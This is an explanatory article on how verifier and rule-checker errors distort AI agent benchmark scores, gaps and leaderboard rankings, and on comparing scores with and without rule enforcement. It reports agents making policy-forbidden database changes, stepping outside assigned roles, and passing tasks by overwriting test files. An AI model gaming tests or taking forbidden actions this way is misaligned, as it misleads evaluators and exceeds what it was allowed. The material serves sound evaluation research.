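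Adding more judges has the same weakness. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Iyengar compared a majority vote over nine calls with a single call to a randomly chosen model judge. The single call rejected 6.9% of correct answers, and the vote rejected 4.5%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have rejected only about 0.02%. The share of wrong answers accepted rose slightly, from 50.7% with the single call to 53.4% with the vote, because most of the judges made the same mistake on many of them. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the vote reduced false acceptances by about a quarter.

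### Telling fixed and independent errors apart

An auditor can separate the two kinds of error by running the verifier several times on a solution known to be correct, each time in a fresh environment. Suppose the auditor runs the verifier four times on each of 100 tasks, and it wrongly rejects the correct solution in 24% of the 400 runs.

| Result for a task | Independent errors | Fixed errors |
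|---|---|---|
| Passes all four times | 33 tasks | 76 tasks |
| Passes sometimes | 66 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Fails all four times | Fewer than 1 task | 24 tasks |

Running each solution once would produce about 24 failures in both cases.

Wang and colleagues use a version of this check when building SWE-Bench++. They run each task's reference solution three times in separate containers and keep the task only if the results are identical. If a test randomly rejects the solution 24% of the time, the three results will differ in 55% of cases. If it does so 2% of the time, they will differ in only 6% of cases, and an auditor would need about 148 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

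Fixed errors can affect many tasks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a home-made SWE-bench evaluator that rejected the known correct patch on 23 of 50 tasks every time. Nine of these failures occurred because the evaluator ran the Django and SymPy tests with the wrong program. A perfect agent would have scored at most 54% with that evaluator, no matter how many attempts it made.

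Even a narrow test normally passes the reference solution, so the auditor also needs a second solution that takes a different approach, and a person has to confirm that it meets the stated requirement. If the reference passes every time and the second solution fails every time, the test is too narrow. If the second solution passes on some runs and fails on others, the failures more likely come from an unstable test or environment.

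## When do verifier errors shrink a difference between two agents, and when do they reverse it?

People mostly use benchmark scores to judge which of two agents is better and by how much. Some verifier errors cancel in this comparison. If a broken test fails two agents that both solved the task, each loses credit for one task and the gap between their scores stays the same. How much of the error cancels overall depends on whether the verifier makes errors at the same rates on both agents' runs.

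### Equal error rates shrink the gap

Suppose *a* and *r* are the same for both agents. The formula for the measured score can be written as *m* = *a* + *J*θ, so when one agent's score is subtracted from the other's, *a* drops out:

*m*₁ − *m*₂ = *J*(θ₁ − θ₂)

With *a* at 10% and *r* at 20%, *J* is 0.7. Two agents with true success rates of 40% and 60% then score 38% and 52%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. As long as *J* is positive, the better agent has the higher expected score, and the measured gap is smaller than the true one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for model judges and describes the judge as a linear filter.

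A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of independent runs needed to detect a difference grows roughly with 1/*J*², so a verifier with a *J* of 0.7 requires about twice as many runs as a perfect one. Different readings of Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro give values of *J* from 0.34 to 0.68, which would require about two to nine times as many runs as a perfect verifier.

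The most accurate verifier therefore isn't always the best one for comparing agents. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. One judge is 90% accurate but catches only 57% of the violations, while the other is 85% accurate and catches 76%. The more accurate judge gets its accuracy largely from the harmless responses, which are far more common. Its *J* is 0.49, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 4.9 points. The less accurate judge has a *J* of 0.61, so the same gap would appear as 6.1 points.

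In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, choosing the judge with the highest *J* identified the one that ranked the models best in 75% of cases, against 68% when choosing by accuracy. Collot and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which always orders judges the same way as *J*. The simulation assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model, which is what makes *J* the right measure.

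### Which ratios survive

Claims about agents are often ratios, such as "solves 50% more tasks" or "fails half as often", and verifier errors affect ratios differently from gaps. If the verifier never accepts a wrong run, each score is θ(1 − *r*), and the factor 1 − *r* cancels when one score is divided by the other. The ratio of success rates is then correct even if nobody knows *r*. If the verifier never rejects a correct run, the recorded failure rate is (1 − θ)(1 − *a*), so the ratio of failure rates is correct whatever the value of *a*.

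The table shows both cases for the agents with true success rates of 40% and 60%. The success ratio is the stronger agent's success rate divided by the weaker agent's, and the failure ratio is the weaker agent's failure rate divided by the stronger agent's.

| Verifier | Scores | Gap | Success ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% and 60% | 20 points | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| *a* = 10%, *r* = 20% | 38% and 52% | 14 points | 1.37 | 1.29 |
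| *a* = 0, *r* = 20% | 32% and 48% | 16 points | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| *a* = 10%, *r* = 0 | 46% and 64% | 18 points | 1.39 | 1.50 |

Epidemiologists derived this result for tests that sometimes miss a disease. CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias* includes a figure, credited to a 1977 paper by Copeland, in which a true risk ratio of 2 remains 2 however many cases the test misses, provided it never diagnoses the disease in a healthy person. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* (De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues, 2018) proves the same for vaccine effectiveness, which is one minus a risk ratio. Swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" gives the result for failure ratios.

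A few false acceptances only slightly shrink the ratio between two success rates when both rates are high. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, consider a trial in which 80% of patients respond to the treatment and 40% respond to the control. If the questionnaire wrongly counts 5% of the non-responders in each group as responders, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.88.

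At low success rates, the same error matters much more. Two agents that truly solve 2% and 4% of tasks would score 6.9% and 8.8% with *a* at 5%, so an agent that is twice as good appears only 1.3 times as good. At high success rates, false rejections similarly shrink the relative difference in failure rates. Agents with true success rates of 90% and 95% score 81% and 85.5% with *r* at 10%, so the better agent appears to fail about three quarters as often as the other, when it really fails half as often.

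One of Cappelleri and Chambers's case studies shows how much correcting for errors can change a ratio. In a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), 48% of the men on the drug and 14% of those on placebo counted as responders, a ratio of 3.5. The questionnaire had an estimated false acceptance rate of 12%, so nearly all of the placebo responses could have been false. After correction, the rates were 43% and 2%. This widened the gap from 34 to 41 points but raised the ratio from 3.5 to almost 19. With a false acceptance rate of 13%, the corrected ratio would have been about 39. A ratio involving an agent whose score is close to *a* is similarly unreliable.

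### Unequal error rates can reverse the order

All of these results require the verifier to have the same error rates for both agents. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) argues that medical researchers should normally assume that error rates differ between groups, because validation studies are usually too small to show that they are equal. Another reason to assume different rates for agents is that *a* depends on which mistakes an agent makes.

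When the rates differ, the simplest approach is to count errors as shares of all runs. Let *b* be an agent's false acceptances minus its false rejections, each as a share of all its runs. This is the bias of a single score, (1 − θ)*a* − θ*r*. The bias of the gap is the difference between the two:

(*m*₁ − *m*₂) − (θ₁ − θ₂) = *b*₁ − *b*₂

The identity holds for any error rates. The order of two agents reverses when the weaker agent's *b* exceeds the stronger agent's by more than the true gap. In the following example, *r* is 10% for both agents, but the verifier accepts 5% of the stronger agent's wrong runs and 25% of the weaker agent's.

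| | True success rate | False acceptances | False rejections | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent, *a* = 5% | 60% | 2.0 points | 6.0 points | 56.0% |
| Weaker agent, *a* = 25% | 55% | 11.25 points | 5.5 points | 60.75% |

The errors lower the stronger agent's score by 4 points and raise the weaker agent's by 5.75, so a true lead of 5 points becomes a deficit of 4.75. The two scores would be level if the weaker agent's *a* were about 14% instead of 25%.

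Unequal errors can also exaggerate a gap. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell by 16.4 points and Llama 4 Scout's by only 2.4. If the strengthened tests are right, the original gap of 66.4 points was 14 points too large, because the original tests wrongly accepted many more of the stronger model's solutions. The usual assumption that an imperfect verifier can only understate a difference would then be wrong in this case.

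Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal, though with exam questions instead of agent tasks. The models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Judging models classified each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, by whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true result.

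| Subject and judge | True accuracy, Gemma and Qwen | Judged accuracy, Gemma and Qwen | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 76.6% and 71.8% | 69.9% and 82.6% | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 76.6% and 71.8% | 66.7% and 78.2% | +4.8 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 73.8% and 73.5% | 77.6% and 82.2% | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 33.4% and 30.8% | 72.3% and 69.8% | +2.6 | +2.5 |

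In biology, both judges scored the worse model well above the better one. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers in the calibration sample but only about 1% of Qwen's. The other judge also rejected about 25% of Gemma's, which suggests that something about Gemma's answers caused the rejections. Gemma may have chosen the right option but given reasoning that didn't support it. In that case, the judges were correct about the reasoning, and the rejections count as errors only because the answer key defines success as choosing the right option.

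The law result looks much better, mostly by luck. Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, so the two errors canceled. A correct gap therefore doesn't show that either score is correct. In mathematics the models were practically tied, but the judge's verdicts gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. When two agents are that close, even a small difference between their error rates can make one appear better.

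### Agent-specific errors on SWE-bench Verified

The best evidence on how much verifier error differs between agents comes from *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026), which analysed the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified using Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests. Those tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, a variation that chance alone doesn't explain. If two agents at these extremes both scored 75%, false acceptances would account for about 8 points of one score and 17 points of the other. Most agents' rejection rates are closer together, with a spread of about 2 points, but neighbours on the leaderboard typically have scores only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

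Yu and colleagues report that the stronger tests changed all 30 ranks. The leading agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, lost 16.6 points and dropped to fifth, while the second-placed agent, which uses Gemini 3 Pro, lost 12 and moved into first. In terms of the identity, the leader had 4.6 more points of false acceptances than the second-placed agent, which turned its lead of 1.4 points into a deficit of 3.2. Yu and colleagues suggest that the leader's patches may handle unusual cases less well.

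Dong, Zhan and Hu's control experiment is a reason not to read much into the new order, except perhaps for the leader. Of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose original scores differed, the stronger tests reversed 8. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random, which uses no information about the patches, also reversed about 8, with a 95% range of 4 to 11.

Similarly, in an older result, the test-writing tool UTBoost lowered scores by an average of only 0.7 points but changed 24 of the 30 ranks. When scores are this close together, almost any change to the benchmark changes the ranks, so a large number of rank changes is weak evidence of how bad the original tests were.

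The stronger tests did help to separate agents that were further apart. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Afterwards, only five were. The 18 agents that left the top group were still almost impossible to rank, since only one of their 153 pairs differed significantly. A better verifier can therefore narrow down the top group without identifying the best agent.

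These results treat the strengthened tests as correct, but some of those tests are probably too strict. If one agent's correct patches resemble the reference solution more than another's do, overly strict tests would themselves create differences between the agents' scores. There are also no data on false rejections for each agent, so Dong, Zhan and Hu could only simulate them. The simulated errors rarely made any pair of neighbouring agents distinguishable.

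### A gap made by ungraded runs

Error rates can also differ because the verifier never runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard covering several benchmarks, ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools and decides when it acts). One scaffold, Tool-Calling, was written for the benchmark, and the other, HAL's Generalist, is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database, the Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. Someone choosing a scaffold could easily conclude from these scores that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate.

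*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how runs end. τ-bench checks the database only if the agent ends the run with a tool, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sends the customer a closing message and exits by itself. The customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, and when it doesn't, the check never happens and the system records a score of zero. The verifier graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

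Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agent's recorded actions in the same version of the environment and applying the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy across all its runs rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap became a tie. Tool-Calling's scores barely changed. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded | Tool-Calling, all runs graded |
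|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| o3 | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 32% | 22% |

The order of the two scaffolds reversed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the Generalist's scores is based on 40 to 82 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Among the 27 leaderboard runs that used either scaffold, grading everything reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orders.

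The two agents tie under τ-bench's rule, which is known to pass an agent that does nothing when the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks of this kind, so some of the recovered successes may be false acceptances. The evidence is firmer on tasks that require a change to the database, where the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing runs on those tasks contained the required change, so the leaderboard had recorded solved tasks as failures.

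Liu's replay probably understates the Generalist's gain. When Liu tested the replay on Generalist runs that the benchmark had already graded, it agreed with the original grade 84% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were runs that the benchmark had passed and the replay failed. The scaffolds also differ in ways unrelated to grading. For example, Tool-Calling gives the model the airline's policy at the start, whereas the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

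HAL's maintainers reproduced the problem within five weeks of Liu's report. The leaderboard now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's, but the scores are unchanged.

Two agents can also face different error rates when a leaderboard scores them with different versions of the verifier. Liu regraded old τ²-bench runs with newer releases of its verification code. One release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. This changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In another case, the software misread the format of four files of telecom runs and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Those scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed a result, so a reader who saw only the final score could have concluded that the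 agent was very poor.

### Reading a leaderboard in groups

When neighbouring agents are this close, ranking them implies more precision than the data support. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested every pair of neighbours among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified in *Coding Agents Have Converged* and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Typical neighbours had 61 such tasks and scores one task apart, so each agent passed about half of the 61. For the difference to be significant, one agent would have to pass about 39 of them, giving it a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points.

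On the larger SWE-bench Test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a wider range of agents, the same method separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The leading agents on SWE-bench Verified have scores too close to tell apart with only 500 tasks.

A more honest presentation puts agents into groups. One rule goes through the agents from best to worst and starts a new group whenever an agent is significantly worse than the best agent in the current group. *Coding Agents Have Converged* finds three groups of 8, 12 and 10 agents by this rule, or two groups of 19 and 11 after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Dong, Zhan and Hu's stricter method put 23 agents in the top group. The boundaries depend on how much evidence the rule requires to split a group, so an agent just below a boundary isn't clearly worse than one just above it.

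Two agents in the same group aren't necessarily equally good, either, because a real difference of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected. The choice of tasks can also change a gap by that much. When *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gave equal weight to each of the 12 codebases in SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two agents changed by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs within the top ten.

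Grouping accounts for chance but not for verifier bias. If the tests accept more of one agent's wrong patches, adding tasks of the same kind will make the false lead more statistically significant. Rechecking only the tasks on which two agents' verdicts differ is also not enough. The two leading agents on SWE-bench Verified differ on 36 tasks, and each passed 18 that the other failed. But both passed another 378, and one of them may have passed some of those with a wrong patch.

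The graded fraction, the share of an agent's runs that the verifier judged, takes much less work to report. Liu proposes publishing it beside every score and counting ungraded runs separately from failures. The Generalist's entry would be 30% accuracy with 51% graded. The other 49% of runs could all have failed or all have passed, so the score under τ-bench's rule could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%. Tool-Calling had 98% of its runs graded, so the rest could add at most 2 points to its score. The two graded fractions would have been enough to show that the 13-point gap did not establish which scaffold was better.

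## How should scores with and without enforcement of rules be compared?

Many agent tasks come with rules about how to do them. An airline's agent must refuse to cancel certain tickets, and a coding agent may have to reproduce a bug before fixing it. To find out how much such a rule lowers an agent's score, evaluators compare its scores with and without the rule. They must judge whether the agent completed the task in each run and whether it followed the rule, and either judgment can be wrong.

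Evaluators use "enforcement" for two procedures. One is to re-score finished runs, counting any success that broke the rule as a failure. This leaves the runs unchanged and can only lower the score or leave it the same. The other is to put a gate between the agent and its tools that blocks forbidden actions during the run. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so the gate produces different runs, and the score can go up or down.

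### Re-scoring the same runs

For each run, let *S* be 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it didn't. Let *C* be 1 if the agent truly kept the rule, and *V* be 1 if the rule checker says that it did. Assume for now that *S* is known without error. Writing E[·] for the average over all runs, there are three scores:

- E[*S*], the unenforced score
- E[*SC*], the true enforced score
- E[*SV*], the measured enforced score

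The true drop is E[*S*] − E[*SC*], which equals E[*S*(1 − *C*)], the share of runs in which the agent did the task but broke the rule. The measured drop puts *V* in place of *C*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

measured drop − true drop = E[*SC*(1 − *V*)] − E[*S*(1 − *C*)*V*]

The first term counts false flags, which are successes that followed the rule but that the checker rejected. The second counts missed violations. If a checker's only errors are false flags, it understates the enforced score and overstates how much enforcing the rule lowers the score. Missed violations alone have the opposite effect.

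Suppose that an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and keeps the rule in 45 of those 60.

| Rule checker's errors on the 60 successes | Unenforced score | Enforced score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 5 false flags | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 missed violations | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 of each | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The rule checker's errors affect the score only on runs that completed the task, because a run that failed the task scores zero whatever the checker decides. An error rate measured over all runs can therefore mislead. For instance, if failed runs usually end before the rule comes into play and are easy to check, the overall rate may understate the rate on completed runs.

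False flags inflate the measured drop in score by the largest proportion when violations are rare. The five false flags in the table are 11% of the compliant successes, and they inflate the drop by a third. If the agent had broken the rule in only 2 of its 60 successes, the same 11% false-flag rate would turn a true drop of 2 points into a measured drop of more than 8.

The task verdict, *T*, can also be wrong. The measured drop is E[*T*(1 − *V*)], the share of runs that the benchmark records as passes and the rule checker flags. When the task verifier wrongly rejects a success, the run counts toward neither score, so this error can only shrink the drop. Suppose the rule checker is perfect and the task verifier rejects 20% of the successes in the example, at the same rate whether or not they broke the rule. The scores are then 48 and 36, so the drop is 12 points instead of 15, although the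 share of successes that broke the rule is still a quarter.

False acceptances by the task verifier widen the drop only if the rule checker also flags those runs. That is likely when the rule forbids the shortcut that fooled the verifier, such as overwriting the test files on SWE-Lancer. Suppose four of the 40 failed runs pass this way and a rule forbids editing tests. The unenforced score becomes 64, the enforced score stays at 45, and the drop is 19 points. Four of those points should not be counted as performance lost to the rule, because the agent never did the task in those runs and enforcement only removed the verifier's errors.

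The true drop in score from enforcing the rules is at least as large as the measured drop if the task verifier never accepts failed work and the rule checker never flags compliant work.

### Completion under policy

ST-WebAgentBench (Levy et al.) uses this kind of re-scoring as a main metric, called completion under policy. Three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of completions broke at least one policy.

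WebVoyager, the weakest agent, also had the smallest drop. It completed 12.8% of the tasks without enforcement and 10.3% under policy, while WorkArena-Legacy completed 26% and 15%. Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's small drop to the agent rarely reaching the points where policies apply. The drop can't exceed the unenforced score, so a small drop alone is weak evidence that an agent is careful.

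Some of the recorded violations may be false positives. The benchmark checks whether the agent asked for the user's consent by approximately matching its message to a required template, so an agent that asks properly but in very different words could fail. The two categories with the most violations, consent and "strict execution" (a ban on improvised actions and invented data), together account for 70% of the total.

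More recent benchmarks report drops of very different sizes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that about 27% of GPT-5's successes involved at least one violation, compared with 76% of Mistral's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. The share of retail tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24% when attempts with violations were counted as failures.

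A success passes under this metric only if it meets all six criteria, so false flags can accumulate. If each check wrongly failed 3% of clean runs, independently of the others, 17% of fully clean successes would fail at least one check. GPT-5's true violation rate would then be about 12% instead of 27%, assuming no missed violations. Two of the criteria, following the user's intent and answering the user's questions, are arguably part of doing the task, so some of the gap may reflect incomplete work that the original score missed.

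*AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates with and without violations differ by at most 0.4 points. The benchmark has agents solve tasks drawn from scientific and technical databases. Only two of its 16 task groups can produce a violation, and a forbidden request counts as a violation only if it takes effect, not if the system rejects it.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) uses the opposite convention for agents that work with customer records. Calling a prohibited tool is a violation even if the tool refuses the call. A run in which the agent tries a forbidden transfer, receives an error and then finishes the task correctly would fail under this convention and pass under the other. The two benchmarks define *C* differently, so neither result is a checker error.

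On the CRM tasks with explicit prohibitions, systems obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions, they met every requirement in 82.1%. Systems broke a prohibition in 8.8% of trials, so ignoring the prohibitions in scoring could raise the 66.8% to at most 75.6%. At least 6.5 points of the 15.3-point difference must therefore come from differences between the two sets of tasks rather than from enforcing the prohibitions.

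A rule can also apply to what the agent does or to what it concludes. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on industrial data analysis in which a failed check, such as an unreliable gauge, rules out the next analysis. According to the execution records, 13 models made the right decision only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. But experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of such points (95% interval 31% to 61%). The two figures come from different samples, and they also reflect different rules. The execution score counts running the forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report.

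Comparing the two scores requires publishing the right counts as well as defining the rule. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) sorts each answered run as violated, correct, or clean but not correct. The share of correct runs is the enforced score. The unenforced score can't be calculated from these counts, because the violated runs include both completed and failed tasks. If 50% of runs were correct and 20% violated, the unenforced score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The benchmark also publishes the number of runs with no usable answer but leaves them out of the denominator, which favors models that refuse to start hard tasks.

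### What two separate percentages can establish

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 358 repository tasks with developer-style constraints, such as which files to change, which tests to run and what to report at the end. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the coding tool Cline, completed 43.6% of the tasks according to the repositories' own tests. It passed every item on the constraint checklist for 19.0% of the tasks.

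The two percentages describe overlapping sets of tasks, and the 19.0% may include tasks that the agent never completed. They still give a lower bound. Since the share of tasks both completed and compliant can't exceed the share that were compliant:

E[*S*(1 − *C*)] = E[*S*] − E[*SC*] ≥ E[*S*] − E[*C*]

The agent completed 156 tasks and complied fully on 68, so it completed at least 88 tasks, or 24.6% of the total, without full compliance. If it complied fully on none of the tasks it completed, that number would be 156. The enforced score therefore lies between 0% and 19.0%.

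These bounds assume that both verdicts are correct. If the checklist wrongly failed some fully compliant tasks, the true value of E[*C*] is above 19.0% and the bound is weaker. The average task has 9.6 items, so a small error rate per item becomes a larger error rate per task. The table assumes that every task has 9.6 items, that errors are independent across items, and that the checklist misses no violations.

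| Compliant items wrongly failed | Compliant tasks that pass the checklist | Truly compliant tasks | Completed without full compliance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 23.1% | 20.5% |
| 5% | 61% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 8.3% | 44% | 43.6% | 0% |

Human checks suggest that the judging model is more often too lenient than too strict. Five engineers labelled 480 checklist items, and the model agreed with their majority on 89.4%. In about 87% of the disagreements, the model was too lenient, accepting partial evidence, steps in the wrong order, or a claim in the agent's report that the agent hadn't acted on. If every remaining disagreement were a false rejection, the model would have wrongly failed about 1.3% of all items, or roughly 2% of the compliant ones. The 2% rate corresponds to the second row of the table, though allowing for missed violations would raise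 the bound again.

However, the engineers saw the same excerpts of evidence as the model. If an excerpt left out the command that proved compliance, both would have marked the item as failed, and the comparison would show no error.

The scoring rule itself creates some false rejections. Some tasks deliberately include conflicting constraints and an instruction specifying which takes priority. An agent that follows this instruction passes the checklist item for the higher-priority constraint but fails the item for the other. The whole task then counts as non-compliant, although the agent did what the developer asked. Zhu, Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the metric as literal completion of the checklist.

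Some constraints may also be impossible to meet. In a separate review of 50 tasks, engineers judged 94% of the individual constraints feasible. Each task has about eight constraints, so if the infeasible ones were spread independently, nearly 40% of tasks would contain at least one, though they may well cluster in fewer tasks. Failing a task with an infeasible constraint, like failing any other broken task, is not evidence that the agent worked carelessly.

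Errors in the completion verdict also change the bound. If one in ten recorded completions were false, true completion would be 39.2% and the bound would fall to 20.2%. If the tests rejected correct patches, the bound would rise. Errors of a few percentage points are possible in either verdict, so 24.6% is too precise a lower bound, but there is still good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 often finished tasks without meeting every constraint.

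### Judging models as rule checkers

Outside benchmarks there is often no reference solution, so companies have a language model judge the agent from its transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such judges with human labels on 120 episodes from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. In 11 episodes, the agent had made a database change that policy required it to refuse, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. In 55 others, the annotators found the agent fully correct.

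The last two columns below apply each judge's error rates to the earlier example of 60 successes, 45 of them compliant. This is only an illustration, since the 120 episodes weren't a simple random sample and the judges ruled on the whole episode, not just policy compliance.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed | Fully correct episodes failed | Enforced score (true value 45) | Drop (true value 15) |
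|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 of 11 | 0 of 55 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 10 of 11 | 3 of 55 | 56 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 of 11 | 11 of 55 | 44 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 of 11 | 40 of 55 | 12 | 48 |

The rule appears to remove no successes with the weakest judge, but four fifths of them with the strongest judge and the full policy. The third judge gives a result within a point of the true value because its errors happen to cancel, even though it misses more than half of the violations.

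A simple program compares whether the task called for any change to the database with whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 correct episodes, but it can't tell a correct change from an incorrect one. In 25 of the 29 wrong decisions about database changes that it missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

The human labels on policy were also inconsistent. The two annotators, one of whom was Im, agreed on 65% of episodes at first and on 74% after clarifying the criterion. Labeling every episode compliant would have matched the final policy labels 69% of the time, and none of the main evaluators did significantly better. *C* may therefore be harder to establish than *S*, even for people who can consult the policy.

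### Blocking forbidden actions while the agent works

When a gate enforces the rules, the scores with and without enforcement come from separate sets of runs. The difference between them includes everything the agent did differently because of the gate, as well as chance variation between runs.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared rules that agents are told about with rules that the system enforces. In each team of three agents, a planner read the requirements, an executor edited the files, and a verifier approved the result. In one condition, the prompt assigned these roles, but all three agents shared tools and message history. In another, operating-system permissions kept each agent to its role.

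The instructed teams passed 42.7% of 150 runs and the enforced teams 40.5% of 148. The difference isn't statistically significant, but each rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Behaviour changed much more than the pass rate, so comparing pass rates alone would miss this effect of enforcement. With enforcement, attempts by the verifier to edit the executor's code fell from 256 to 72, while cases of the executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416.

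Re-scoring the instructed runs would instead measure how many of their successes involved an agent stepping outside its role. That number could be large even though the two pass rates are close, because teams that lose a shortcut may find another way to finish.

A third condition enforced the roles but let the agents share their message history. These teams passed 48.0% of their runs, apparently 7.5 points better than the teams with enforced roles and separate histories. But only 102 of the 150 planned runs counted, mainly because a usage quota on Gemini 3 Flash had cut off 48. Counting the missing runs as failures lowers the rate to 32.7% and puts these teams about 7 points behind instead of ahead. If all the missing runs had passed, the rate would have been about 65%.

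Neither extreme is plausible, and the 48.0% is not fair either, because it leaves out nearly all the runs by one of the three models. Comparing only the 100 task-and-model combinations completed under both conditions avoids this problem, and the difference between conditions is then well within what chance could produce. Kim and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

### Gates that reject valid requests

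Im also tested whether gates prevent forbidden changes to the database. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 τ²-bench tasks three times under each of four conditions, for 2,160 episodes. Whenever the agent tried to change the database under a gated condition, GPT-4.1 mini first checked the draft against the policy.

| Condition | What happens when the check fails |
|---|---|
| No gate | No check takes place |
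| Verification | The system records the objection and the change goes ahead |
| Correction | The agent gets the objection and may redraft up to twice; the last draft goes ahead even if it fails |
| Safe termination | As above, but if the last draft fails, the system blocks it and ends the episode |

Without a gate, agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), nearly all on airline tasks. The paired results imply that they did so in 54 of 540 episodes under the strictest condition, and none of the differences was significant after adjustment for multiple tests. That condition allowed a change only if the checker approved it, so the checker must have missed the violations in those 54 episodes.

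The gate also rejected valid requests. On retail tasks with GPT-4.1, 17 outcomes that were right without a gate became wrong under the strictest condition, while 4 went from wrong to right. An outcome counts as right here if the agent changed the database exactly when the task called for it. This difference was not significant after adjustment either, but two traced episodes show how such losses can happen.

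The checker saw only the most recent messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one episode, the system had reported that a customer's order was still pending, and so could be changed, but this information began at character 950. The checker rejected the agent's valid change five times, and the system ended the episode. In the other, the messages in which the customer had proved their identity were no longer recent enough for the checker to see, and the agent gave up after three rejections. The benchmark correctly recorded both episodes as failures, but the checker had caused them.

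Im didn't measure how much of the overall result this defect explains. The finding therefore applies to one faulty gate run by a small model, and is weak evidence of what a well-built gate could do.

Counting violations alone can't reveal this kind of harm, because even a gate that blocks every action would have none. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared two gates that both had no violations on the attack tasks covered by the study's checker. One let the agent complete 57 of 64 normal tasks, and the other 51.

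The same trade-off can appear when an instruction replaces a gate. Peng and colleagues told agents that they were allowed to stop when the evidence was invalid. The top-ranked agent's accuracy then rose from 23% to 79% at points where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% at points where it should have continued. It made slightly fewer correct decisions overall because the second kind of point was nearly five times as common.

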